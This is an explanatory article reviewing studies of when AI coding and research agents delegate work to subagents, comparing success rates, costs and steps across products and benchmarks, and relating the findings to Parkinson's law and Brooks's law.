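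The Planner had to divide the task into subtasks and assign each one to the main agent, an Explorer or a Coder. It could assign them all to the main agent, but asking it to list subtasks and who should do them already suggests that there is work to share out. The orchestrator also had to follow the plan unless the work contradicted it. The 61% excludes the Planner, which is itself a subagent. If it were counted, this set-up's over-delegation rate would be 100%.

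Specialists and the Planner also led the model to delegate more of the team tasks, 74 and 75 respectively, compared with 42 for general subagents. But it became less selective. With general subagents, the share of team tasks it delegated was 38 percentage points higher than the share of solo tasks. The gap was 26 points with specialists and 23 with the Planner.

Ding and colleagues nevertheless recommend specialists, because they scored highest of the three set-ups on the overall index. The index multiplies a score for how well the delegated work matches the researchers' plans by an average of success, speed and cost relative to a single agent, where 50% means no difference. Specialists scored 47.4% on the first measure and general subagents 27.1%, but they were almost level on the second, at 43.8% and 42.9%. A user who doesn't share the researchers' view of when to delegate therefore has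 little reason to prefer specialists.

### What ideal delegation costs

In a fourth set-up, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the researchers' plan along with each task. It then made almost no mistakes about when to delegate, with one unneeded delegation and two missed ones. Its cost index was 23.6%. The index is calculated as

cost index = single agent's cost / (single agent's cost + team's cost)

so the team's cost divided by the single agent's is (1 − 0.236) / 0.236, or about 3.2. A task that costs $1 with one agent costs $3.20 with ideal delegation. The same calculation for steps gives a critical path about 13% shorter, and the success rate was practically unchanged.

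A task can thus be a team task even if a single agent can do it. At least with this model, using the researchers' own plans was modestly faster but cost more than three times as much. Some of the expense may come from the plans. The plan for the survey presentation is hundreds of words long and includes checks before and after each group of subagents, so a shorter plan with fewer checks might cost less.

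When specialists were available and the models could choose whether to delegate, delegation usually cost less than that but still more than working alone. The ratio of delegated cost to solo cost was about 1.5 for GLM-5.3, 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 2.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These ratios cover only tasks that the models delegated and solved.

Across all 166 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was 21.7 percentage points lower with subagents than with a single agent, and each task cost $4.20 more. With subagents, it failed 45 tasks that it had solved alone and solved nine that it had failed alone. Ding and colleagues attribute 33 of the 45 failures to errors that passed from one agent to the next. In a task about teaching assistants' workloads, one subagent took only a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. Others then used the summary to prepare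 the spreadsheet and the email without checking it. The team failed after 41 critical steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol alone had solved the task in 21.

Even when delegation was planned, it helped only if the orchestrator organised it well. One team task asked for a spreadsheet, a slide presentation and an online sheet about course enrolment. GLM-5.3 ran its subagents in parallel and finished in 23 critical steps, compared with 36 alone. GPT-5.6 Sol started four subagents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone.

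Kimi K3 was the only model whose success rate, step count and cost all improved. On the 57 tasks for which it started subagents, it solved 11 more than it had alone, but used only about 1% fewer critical steps and cost only 4% less. Across all the tasks, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points and its average cost fell by $0.40. Much of this improvement had little to do with subagents. Ding and colleagues counted 130 tasks on which Kimi K3 did better in the delegation set-up, and they attribute 89 of those improvements to the main agent working alone.

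The same thing happened with other models. Across all eight, the researchers attribute 305 of the 625 better results, and 254 of the 703 worse ones, to a main agent that started no subagents. The longer prompt or chance must explain those differences. For instance, MiniMax-M3 ran out of steps on one task in the single-agent set-up but finished it in 48 steps in the delegation set-up without starting a subagent. Running the single agent twice would show how much results vary by chance. Until someone does that, Kimi K3's 1% saving in steps is not convincing, although GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.7-point drop is.

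### How far to trust the over-delegation rates

Ding and colleagues sorted the tasks by their descriptions, the tools they required and their expected results. They did not check whether one agent did as well alone, as a strict definition of over-delegation would require. Kimi K3's record gives some reason to doubt the sorting, since the model started no subagents for half of the team tasks and still improved on every measure. The researchers came closer to the strict definition in a separate review of the results. In 124 cases across the eight models, the team succeeded but they blamed unnecessary delegation for its extra cost.

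The over-delegation rate also does not count useless subagents in team tasks. For a literature review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash started five subagents to search five topics, as planned, and then a sixth to write the document. The sixth took 70 steps, while a single agent had needed 51 for the entire task. Because this was a team task, the benchmark's two rates count this run as a correct decision to delegate.

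The prompts may have raised the delegation rates. They included an instruction to delegate only work that took more than one step, but every example showed the orchestrator starting subagents. The survey task's text even describes it as "a multi-agent task". Subagents also added capacity, because each had its own limit of 100 steps. Kimi K3 reached that limit on one task when it worked alone, but solved the task in 67 critical steps with subagents.

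All the models ran in Kimi Code, Moonshot's coding agent, so Kimi K3 was the only one working in its own developer's software. Kimi K3 ran at maximum reasoning effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium, which were their developers' defaults. GPT-5.6 Sol might delegate less in Codex or with different instructions, just as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did with general subagents.

### Orchestrators that cannot work alone

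*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) cannot measure over-delegation, because the orchestrator is not allowed to use tools or answer by itself and so has to delegate. It tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds. In one game, the orchestrator commands a base that it cannot leave, and has to send out scouts to find keys and carriers to bring back treasure chests.

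On MS-Eval, Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, saved the most time through parallel work. Gao and colleagues measure that saving by dividing the total time of all model and tool calls by the time the user waits. Useless subagents can inflate this ratio, but even so, Kimi K2.5 did not come first. Spending more generally went with better results on mathematics and on downloading files, but not on five of the other six kinds of problem.

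Gao and colleagues also tried to separate the benefit of subagents from the benefit of spending more, which was not possible with Anthropic's figures for its research system. They let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a team led by the same model. On writing long texts, the agent scored 26.2 with its normal budget and 31.3 with the larger one, while the team scored 40.5. The extra spending alone therefore accounted for about a third of the team's lead over the agent with the normal budget. The team also beat the agent with the larger budget on two of the three other kinds of problem in this comparison. However, the team's subagents could run on any of six models, so some of its advantage may come from the mix of models rather than from delegation.

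### Where a single agent does better

In *When to Use Subagents*, dated October 2026, Yuan and colleagues do compare a single agent with three existing methods for dividing work among agents and with their own method, which starts a subagent only where it predicts that the task can be split cleanly. They ran the comparison with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, on four benchmarks.

On the two programming benchmarks, the single agent beat all three existing methods with both models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 76.7% of command-line tasks alone and between 67.5% and 71.5% with those methods. The methods also used more tokens, so this is over-delegation by the strict definition. On research and everyday tasks, two of the three methods beat the single agent with both models. Yuan and colleagues' own method did best on those tasks and about as well as the single agent on programming.

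The programming tasks were more tightly coupled than the others. In one command-line task, agents had to make the video game Doom run on a simulated processor. Both agents kept working, but neither could solve the problem. The one building the program did not know how the simulator arranged its memory, and the one testing the program kept rebuilding it and waiting for a version that worked.

In those comparisons, a team could have at most four agents, counting the main one. Yuan and colleagues then varied this limit for their own method. On the everyday tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had these results:

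| Most agents allowed | Score | Input tokens, in millions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.6 | 189 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172 |
| 4 | 71.8 | 185 |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 |

Teams of up to four agents scored higher than the single agent and read slightly fewer tokens, so delegation was worthwhile. Yuan and colleagues suggest that four worked best because these tasks split naturally into three or four parts. Letting subagents start their own subagents, with the limit still at four agents, lowered the score to 66.4 with two layers and 63.2 with three.

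Raising the limit from four agents to six nearly doubled token use and made the results worse. If the system used only the agents it needed, raising the limit should have changed little on tasks with three or four parts. The increase suggests that the system used the extra agents because they were available, although some of the tokens may have gone into retrying failed subtasks.

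## Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code: how many subagents they start and what these add

The teams that Yuan and colleagues tested had at most six agents, but commercial coding agents can start far more. Claude Code created an average of 134 subagents per task on one set of hard programming tasks. Two studies compared such products with and without their subagents. The products often started more subagents for harder tasks, which Parkinson's law does not predict, but the subagents usually added little to the finished program and multiplied its cost.

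### The same 354 tasks with and without subagents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (Kimi K3) on 354 programming tasks. Each product did every task once with subagents available and once without. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at standard prices.

The tasks came from five benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks), agents fix one fault in an existing program, often with only dozens of lines of code. The other four require much more. In RepoZero (150 tasks), agents rewrite Python packages in JavaScript or C libraries in Rust. In NL2Repo (26), they write a Python library from a description, and in ProgramBench (50), they rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code they cannot read. LoopsBench (28) has the longest tasks, each a series of changes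 that depend on one another.

On average, the products created 6.69 subagents for an easy task, 7.53 for a medium one and 15.84 for a hard one. The largest number running at once also rose, on average, from 3.66 on easy tasks to 6.70 on hard ones. Most of the increase in subagents created came from LoopsBench, which accounted for 13 of the 89 hard tasks but 62.9% of the subagents created for them. Without LoopsBench, the averages are about 6.3 subagents for an easy task and 6.9 for a hard one.

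Li and colleagues also ran 30 statistical tests of whether the number of subagents rose with difficulty, taking each product and benchmark separately. Only two showed a reliable increase, one for Codex on SWE-bench Verified and the other for Claude Code on ProgramBench, where the average rose from 10.71 subagents on easy tasks to 31.29 on hard ones. With only 28 tasks, the LoopsBench tests could easily have missed a real increase. It also isn't always a mistake to start no more subagents for a harder task. If a task is hard because one central component is difficult, it has no more parts to share out than an easy task.

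The choice of product affected the number of subagents much more than the difficulty of the task did. On the hard LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code created 133.69 subagents on average and Kimi Code 67.00. The average for all three products was 68.18, so Codex must have created about four. Claude Code therefore started about 35 times as many subagents as Codex on the same tasks, a difference that the work itself can't explain.

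Claude Code writes a script that can start new groups of subagents at each stage of the work, so on these tasks its peak of about 25 running at once was far below the total it created. Kimi Code starts a large batch together and had about 37 running at its peak. In Codex, the main agent does part of the programming itself.

Claude Code and Kimi Code were also running in modes that encourage delegation. Li and colleagues used Claude Code's ultracode setting, which turns on dynamic workflows and is exempt from the usual cap of 20 subagents at once. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* recommends dynamic workflows for jobs such as auditing a codebase or a large migration. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that they use "meaningfully more" than a typical session. The average of 134 therefore comes from a mode meant for large numbers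 of subagents, and a user who never turns it on should expect fewer.

### More tokens, and fewer solved tasks for two products

The percentages that Li and colleagues report for each benchmark translate into these totals:

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subagents created per hard LoopsBench task | about 4 | 134 | 67 |
| Tasks solved without subagents, of 354 | 146 | 164 | 155 |
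| Tasks solved with subagents, of 354 | 154 | 122 | 136 |
| Tokens used, compared with working alone | 3.31 times | 1.41 times | 2.36 times |

The losses for Claude Code and Kimi Code are too large to put down to chance, but the gain for Codex could be. Codex used about 2.6 billion extra tokens to solve eight more tasks, or 324 million for each, compared with 7.69 million per solved task when it worked alone.

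The number of subagents was a poor guide to cost. Codex started the fewest subagents on the hard LoopsBench tasks, but its token use increased the most. Someone who chose it for its low subagent count to save money could have seen the largest increase in their bill.

Claude Code did much worse with subagents on small tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 83% of the tasks alone and 59% with subagents, and its average time rose from 17.5 minutes to 27.8. It solved five tasks only with subagents and 29 only without them. Kimi Code fell from 77% to 59%, and Codex stayed at 71%.

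With subagents, Claude Code solved six of the 28 LoopsBench tasks (21.4%) instead of two (7.1%), including the two it had solved alone. Even if subagents made no difference, four changed results would all go the same way one time in eight. The share of tests passed, averaged over the three products, is better evidence that subagents help on large tasks. With subagents, this share fell by 8.29 percentage points on RepoZero, barely changed on NL2Repo, and rose by 1.24 points on ProgramBench and 4.31 on LoopsBench. The benchmarks are listed here from least to most code required.

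Li and colleagues point out that subagents can solve tasks that an agent working alone fails, even when the total number of tasks solved stays the same. On SWE-bench Verified, Codex solved nine tasks only with subagents and nine others only without them. But each product tried each task just once in each mode, so these differences could be due to chance.

Subagents rarely saved time, which is the most obvious reason to use them. Average time was higher with subagents available in 14 of the 15 comparisons between modes. In 366 cases, a product solved the same task with and without subagents available, and it was faster with them in only 102. In the other 264, the subagents gave the user neither an additional solution nor a faster one, so using them was over-delegation. A quarter of Codex's runs used subagents but never ran two at once, so they could save time only by working alongside the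 main agent.

### Subagents that use up the time

Li and colleagues read all 1,062 runs with subagents available and found 804 coordination failures in 650 of them. The most common, with 154 instances, was what they call "fan-out budget exhaustion," in which the orchestrator starts many subagents in parallel and uses so much of the available time and resources on them that too little remains for the work that decides whether the task succeeds.

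When Claude Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files, the main agent began writing the basic structure while a script started subagents to investigate ten areas of the original program's behaviour. The script then started more subagents to criticise the findings. At the deadline, the system stopped the unfinished subagents before they could report, and the main agent was left with a program that would not compile. Everyone in Parkinson's office was also busy, but official A still sent his letter that evening.

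Kimi Code also failed on tailspin. It started 17 subagents to study the program and none to write it. The main agent waited for all their reports, ran out of time while planning the program and passed none of the 785 tests.

Another Claude Code run comes close to Parkinson's second factor, because some subagents' findings made work for another subagent. The task was to translate part of the base58 library. A script combined the findings, up to 60 from each line of investigation, into an 80,000-character brief for the subagent that was supposed to write the code. Besides dealing with the brief, that subagent investigated the same questions again, and it ran out of time before it produced the required file.

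Starting many subagents is sometimes sensible. Li and colleagues illustrate delegation with Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, in 40 minutes. The main agent spent the first 17.5 minutes studying the original and writing the code that all the commands would share. It then divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. Using 20 made sense because the subagents could write the commands separately.

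The main agent then waited for the whole batch to finish. It assumed that the subagents had two hours, when only 22.5 minutes remained. Two reported that they had finished, at 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, but the main agent kept waiting for the other 18 and did nothing with the results. At 40 minutes the system stopped everything. Five of the 18 had already saved their code. The program compiled, but it lacked several commands, including seq, and passed 92 of 440 tests.

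Li and colleagues classify this as a timing failure, one of 128 instances of subagents ending too early. If the main agent had given the batch 15 minutes, it would have had about seven minutes left to collect the finished commands, write a missing one and test the program.

Without a deadline, the tailspin and seqtk runs might have succeeded, though they would have taken longer and cost more. The time limits also make some comparisons hard to interpret. On ProgramBench, Claude Code's runs averaged 39 minutes with or without subagents, and it passed fewer than 2% of the tests either way. Codex took about 25 minutes and passed more than half. Claude Code's result probably reflects the deadline more than the value of its subagents.

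Agents also interfered with each other's files by writing to the same place at once, which can overwrite another agent's work. This accounted for 62.9% of the failures in Codex. In one run, a subagent replaced the main agent's files with a differently organised version, and the main agent had to reconcile the two. The program still passed its test, so the extra work would not show up in a score.

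Subagents were useful when they had separate jobs or provided a second attempt. In one Kimi Code run, eight subagents prepared and checked the files around a program while the main agent wrote its central algorithm. This cut the time from 734 seconds to 468, and the program passed every test both with and without subagents. In another run, Codex combined its own attempt at rebuilding a game environment with a subagent's and passed 292 of 391 tests. Without subagents, it had produced a program that would not build. Li and colleagues chose these cases because the result was better or came faster with subagents, so the cases don't show how often subagents help.

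### A few percentage points for about three times the cost

A second study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), allowed more time and did not use the modes that encourage delegation. Codex had up to four hours per task and could decide when the program was finished. The researchers added one sentence that allowed the main agent to delegate independent parts "when useful" and choose how many subagents to start. Without that sentence, Codex would not have started any.

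They drew 30 tasks at random from each of ProgramBench and NL2Repo, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones. The score is the average share of hidden tests that the finished program passed:

| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with subagents | Cost alone | Cost with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
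| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score by 1.2 to 4.7 points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. The costs for the two later models are calculated at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, so they reflect token use rather than actual bills. More than half of the 4.7-point gain comes from one task, which GPT-6.1 Sol mostly failed when working alone and mostly solved with subagents.

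Gains from subagents on individual tasks were unreliable. Two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up differed by an average of about 7 points per ProgramBench task. On 10 of the 30 tasks, subagents helped in one comparison and hurt in the other. A user who tried a single project once with subagents and once without would learn very little about which was better.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better alone than with subagents until the team had spent about $23 on an average ProgramBench task. With $3 spent on each, the single agent had passed 67.6% of the tests, while the team had passed none because it had not yet built a program that ran.

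Lyu and colleagues also let the main agent start subagents that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. On NL2Repo, these subagents accounted for only 3% of the total cost, but the team still cost 1.7 times as much as a single agent and scored 2.4 points lower.

Nearly all of that increase came from the main agent, which cost 1.6 times as much as a single agent doing the whole job. With the more capable Sol subagents, it still cost 1.3 times as much. Parkinson's official A is likewise busier with six subordinates than with none. Some of the main agent's extra tokens may have gone into useful checks, but with Luna subagents they did not produce a better program. An orchestrator can therefore use more tokens than an agent working alone, even without counting its subagents' tokens.

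### The atlas task and one added sentence

In one round of ProgramBench runs, GPT-5.6 Sol started 331 subagents for the 30 tasks, and only two of them wrote any code for the finished programs. Most of the others ran the original program with different inputs and reported what it did. These checks were valuable on some hard tasks, so the subagents that wrote no code were not all unnecessary.

One of the hard tasks was atlas, a tool that manages the structure of databases. GPT-5.6 Sol working alone tended to stop once its own checks passed, while many of the hidden tests still failed. Lyu and colleagues then added a sentence to the single agent's prompt that told it to try all of the original program's commands, options and input formats before writing any code, record the results, and check its own program against them.

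| Set-up on atlas | Tests passed | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 47% | $2.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with subagents | 77% | $31.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone, with the added sentence | 75% | $3.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 88% | $4.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with subagents | 90% | $11.70 |

The subagents' pass rate was about two points higher than that of the single agent with the extra sentence, but they cost $27 more. Whether this was over-delegation depends on the single agent's instructions. The subagents were a great help compared with a single agent that stopped too early, but almost all waste compared with one instructed to check its work.

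Atlas gained the most from subagents of the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks on which Lyu and colleagues compared these set-ups. Across all 16, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by a mean of 8.8 points and a median of 4.9. The sentence raised it by a mean of 6.7 points and a median of 1.3, so it helped a great deal on a few tasks and much less on a typical one.

The sentence's effect also depended on the surrounding software. When the same model ran in dsh, a coding agent from DeepSeek, it passed 49.8% of the atlas tests without the sentence and 50.3% with it. Most real projects don't have a finished program to copy. On four hard NL2Repo tasks, which have only a written description, Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to check every example in the description, and its score fell on all four.

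Both remedies were less useful with the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol. It worked alone for an average of 67 minutes on the 16 hard tasks, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Subagents raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by only 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 points for GPT-6 Sol. A company that measured the value of subagents with one model could be paying for a benefit that the next model provides without them.

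### Runs of up to 20 hours

Working alone on atlas and three other hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after 10 to 27 minutes, although it had four hours. This is the opposite of Parkinson's better-known line about work filling the time available. Because of these early stops, Lyu and colleagues also ran agents that had to continue each time they stopped, to test whether subagents helped when no agent could finish early. They told one version to use up to 20 subagents "aggressively."

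On delta, a program that displays the differences between files, the single agent passed 75.2% of the tests after 20 hours and $260. The team passed 91.5% after 8.5 hours and $1,201. The team had already reached 84.0% when it had spent $260, so its higher spending doesn't fully explain its advantage. On lightningcss, a tool for compressing web style sheets, the two scored almost the same. On solar, which compiles programs written in the language Solidity, the single agent scored 66.4% and the team 46.0%, in part because the team's main agent added a check that rejected valid programs.

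A fresh context is one good reason to start a subagent, but a single agent can get one by clearing its own context. Lyu and colleagues took GPT-6.1 Sol's unfinished version of delta and restarted the agent with an empty context every three hours. At a total cost of $153, two such attempts had passed 91.7% and 89.3% of the tests, compared with 90.1% for a team and 82.5% for the agent that kept its old context. In its next hour, the agent that kept its context ran 55 checks, 52 of them on syntax highlighting, which concerned only one of the 173 tests it was failing.

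Restarts did not close the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, where the single agent had written all 7,728 lines of its program in one file and the team had divided its code among 22 files. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the team's better organisation helped. In separate four-hour runs on delta, they gave a single agent the team's instruction to split the work into modules and test each one. It averaged 57.6%, compared with 54.1% without the instruction and 67.9% for a team, so the instruction accounts for at most about a quarter of the team's lead. Their only other evidence is that the better-organised program scored higher, which does not prove that its organisation was the reason.

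Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to filling the time available. In most of its four-hour runs, it first stopped after about 3 hours and 55 minutes, and when given eight hours it worked for nearly all of them. On delta, its score stayed at 74.8% for almost five hours while it wrote about 2,800 more lines of code. However, its instructions told it to keep comparing its program with the original until the time ran out, which may explain why it kept working.

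### Does the work determine the headcount?

Lyu and colleagues also gave Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, ten of the random ProgramBench tasks, with permission to delegate but without ultracode. It started four to 13 subagents on each of four tasks, all of them hard, and no more than two on each of the other six. On three of the four hard tasks, the team scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than the single agent, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. On the six tasks with few subagents, the scores differed by less than two points. So, unlike Parkinson's official A, Opus 5.5 put most of its subagents where they could help.

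It was less selective on NL2Repo. It started one to five subagents on each of the ten tasks, and its average score did not rise. On markupsafe, a small library for handling text in web pages, it passed every test both alone and with two subagents, but using the subagents raised the cost from about $1 to about $2. This small waste counts as over-delegation by the strict definition.

Lyu and colleagues also found that newer models from one company started fewer subagents. On the 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, the median number of subagents fell from 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol to four with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the four hard tasks where they compared the subagents' contributions, GPT-5.6 Sol's subagents wrote none of the final code, while GPT-6.1 Sol's wrote between 42% and 72% of it. This change is the opposite of what Parkinson described, where officials add subordinates and leave each with less real work.

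These results contradict Parkinson's claim that the number of officials and the amount of work are unrelated. The relationship is still loose, because the model and the product can matter more than the task. Opus 5.5 started six subagents on delta and 12 on solar, but Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3, given the same sentence of permission, started none on either. MiniMax-M3 was also the least likely to delegate in MS-Eval.

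Parkinson's other claim, that an office would achieve as much without most of its staff, fits the evidence better. On a typical task in either study, one agent did about as well as a team for much less money. Teams did better mainly on large programs, and even then a better instruction, a cleared context or a newer model sometimes brought most of the same benefit.

Three products and a few benchmarks are not enough to show how coding agents behave in general, and many of the tasks involve writing a whole program from scratch, which is a small part of most programmers' work. Researchers also disagree on which tasks benefit most. Lyu and colleagues found larger gains on hard ProgramBench tasks. They note that Samway and colleagues, who ran a team of agents they had designed on all 200 tasks in the benchmark, found the largest gains on the easy ones.

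## Studies of agent teams: whether agents make work for each other

Agents in a team make work for each other, as Parkinson's second factor predicts, although some of that work is useful. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. A team of three subagents under an orchestrator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent but was, on average, no more successful. On financial analysis, however, the same kind of team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%.

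### The same number of agents with more to discuss

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT tested nine models on six benchmarks. The current version of the study has 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure, up from 180 in the first version, which Kim and Liu (2026) presented in a Google blog post. The researchers fixed the size and structure of each team in advance, so the study shows how much extra work a given team creates, but not how often agents choose to delegate.

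A turn in this table is one round of reasoning and response by one agent:

| Structure | How it works | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% |
| Independent | Three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | Three agents debate for three rounds | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
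| Centralized | An orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | As centralized, but the subagents can also message each other | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The success rates seem to cover only the four benchmarks in the first version. Over all six, the single agent's average works out to about 45.5% and the centralized team's to about 44%.

Comparing teams of the same size separates the effect of communication from that of headcount. Three agents that debated took 14.7 more turns than three that worked separately, but their success rate was 10.7 points higher, so a good part of the debate was useful. Letting an orchestrator's subagents message each other added 16.6 turns, and the success rate fell by 1.1 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those messages are good evidence for Parkinson's second factor, because they added work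 without improving the result.

Kim and colleagues say they gave teams and single agents the same budget of reasoning tokens, an average of 4,800 per task. That would give a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110. Other figures in the study don't fit an equal budget. The listed limits allow a single agent ten steps and three centralized subagents up to 45 in total. The centralized team and the single agent also had almost equal success rates, but the team solved less than a third as many tasks per token. If the teams did get more computation, the comparison was biased in their favour, and they still did no better overall.

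### Brooks's law and the number of pairs

If n agents can all message each other, there are n(n − 1)/2 links between them, because each agent has links to n − 1 others and multiplying by n counts every link twice. A hierarchy has only n − 1 links, because every agent except the orchestrator reports to one other agent.

| Agents | Pairs if all can talk | Links in a hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
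| 7 (as in official A's office) | 21 | 6 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, used this count in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. New programmers also take up the time of colleagues who have to train them. Every subagent is like a new programmer in this respect, because it starts with little more than its brief.

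Brooks's law supports only half of Parkinson's argument, that added staff make work for each other. In Brooks's case, there is real work for the new programmers, but communication cancels the benefit of hiring them. C and D, the subordinates in Parkinson's example, would be unnecessary even if communication took no time.

The number of pairs is an upper limit, because most pairs may never exchange a message. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the turns they observed:

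turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

By this formula, three agents take about 24 turns and six take about 69, so doubling the team nearly triples the turns. Each agent's share rises from about 8 turns to 11 for the same task. The formula is unreliable for large teams, because the main experiments used no more than four agents, and for small ones, because the independent team of three took only 11.4 turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that teams become impractical beyond three or four agents on a fixed budget. But in their smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

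Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build each of eight web applications using a Kimi model. Average tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Parkinson's second factor predicts this rise, in which each agent does more even though more agents share the same job.

Wu, Liang and Hu treat eight agents as the most efficient number, but the average number of tokens per agent can fall while the total rises. If one agent working alone uses 10,000 tokens and each agent in a team of eight uses 5,000, the average halves while the total quadruples. In the experiment, the total rose with team size, and the researchers did not report whether larger teams built better applications.

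A hierarchy avoids most of the conversations between agents, but the orchestrator has to read every subagent's report. If 100 subagents return 1,000 tokens each, it reads 100,000 tokens. It could add es ten more subagents, each in charge of ten others, and read only their 1,000-token summaries, for a total of 10,000 tokens. That would use less of its context window, but the team would now write 110 reports, and the orchestrator would see only summaries of summaries. The ten subagents in the middle would have jobs only because there were so many others below them, like C and D in Parkinson's example.

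### Tasks that gained and tasks that lost

The averages hide large differences between the six benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' study:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized team | Best of the four teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% (centralized) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% (decentralized) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% (decentralized) |
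| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (independent) |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (hybrid) |

The command-line and software results come from only 20 tasks each, so small differences in them mean little, but the gain in finance and the loss in Minecraft are much too large to dismiss.

In one Minecraft task, an agent has to make a wall out of a stone called diorite. A single agent takes three turns to look up the recipe, move the diorite into position and make the wall. The centralized team assigned one subagent to research the recipe, which any agent could look up instantly. A second checked the inventory, which all of them could already see, and a third made the wall. The first two subagents gave the orchestrator two more reports to read but did not improve the wall. This closely resembles what happens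 to the letter in Parkinson's office.

In the financial example, one subagent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. None needed the others' results, and a single agent working through the same sources in sequence covered them less thoroughly. The orchestrator had to combine three reports only because there were three subagents, but this work was worth doing. The work a team creates for itself is wasteful only if it outweighs the benefit of dividing the task.

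Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents bring little once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but their statistics are less convincing than that suggests. The coefficient that passed their strictest check, which allows for there being only six benchmarks, shows only that success rates are higher where a single agent does well, as one would expect. The coefficient for the harm done by adding agents in those cases did not pass (p = 0.105). The 45% threshold did fit 15 of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark on the two programming tests, but on office tasks a team improved on a single agent that already succeeded on 62.9% of them.

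### Checks that correct errors and checks that introduce them

Agents spent some of the extra turns checking. In teams whose agents examined each other's work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7%. The orchestrator was especially good at noticing omissions. Single agents failed to use information that had already been established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. But more communication channels also led to more misunderstandings, such as two agents disagreeing about who had which task. The rate of these coordination failures was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

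Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in each run, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of how many more answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, which is only 1.2 times as many. The 17.2 is also hard to interpret because the researchers recorded no coordination failures in independent teams.

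Checking can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks, three times each, all with GPT-4.1. One design, EvoAgent, scored 79.7%, compared with 76.7% for the single agent. The other five scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points lower than the single agent. Three of those five used fewer tokens than the single agent, so a team doesn't always create more work.

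ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent. On simple maths problems it used 13 times as many and scored 85.3%, compared with the single agent's 94.2%. Fu and colleagues tracked what happened to the first agent's answer in 371 of these problems and found that the team had corrected six wrong answers and spoiled 36 right ones. In one example, the right answer was still in agents' replies but was lost before the final output. In Parkinson's office, by contrast, official A struck out his subordinates' changes before he sent the letter.

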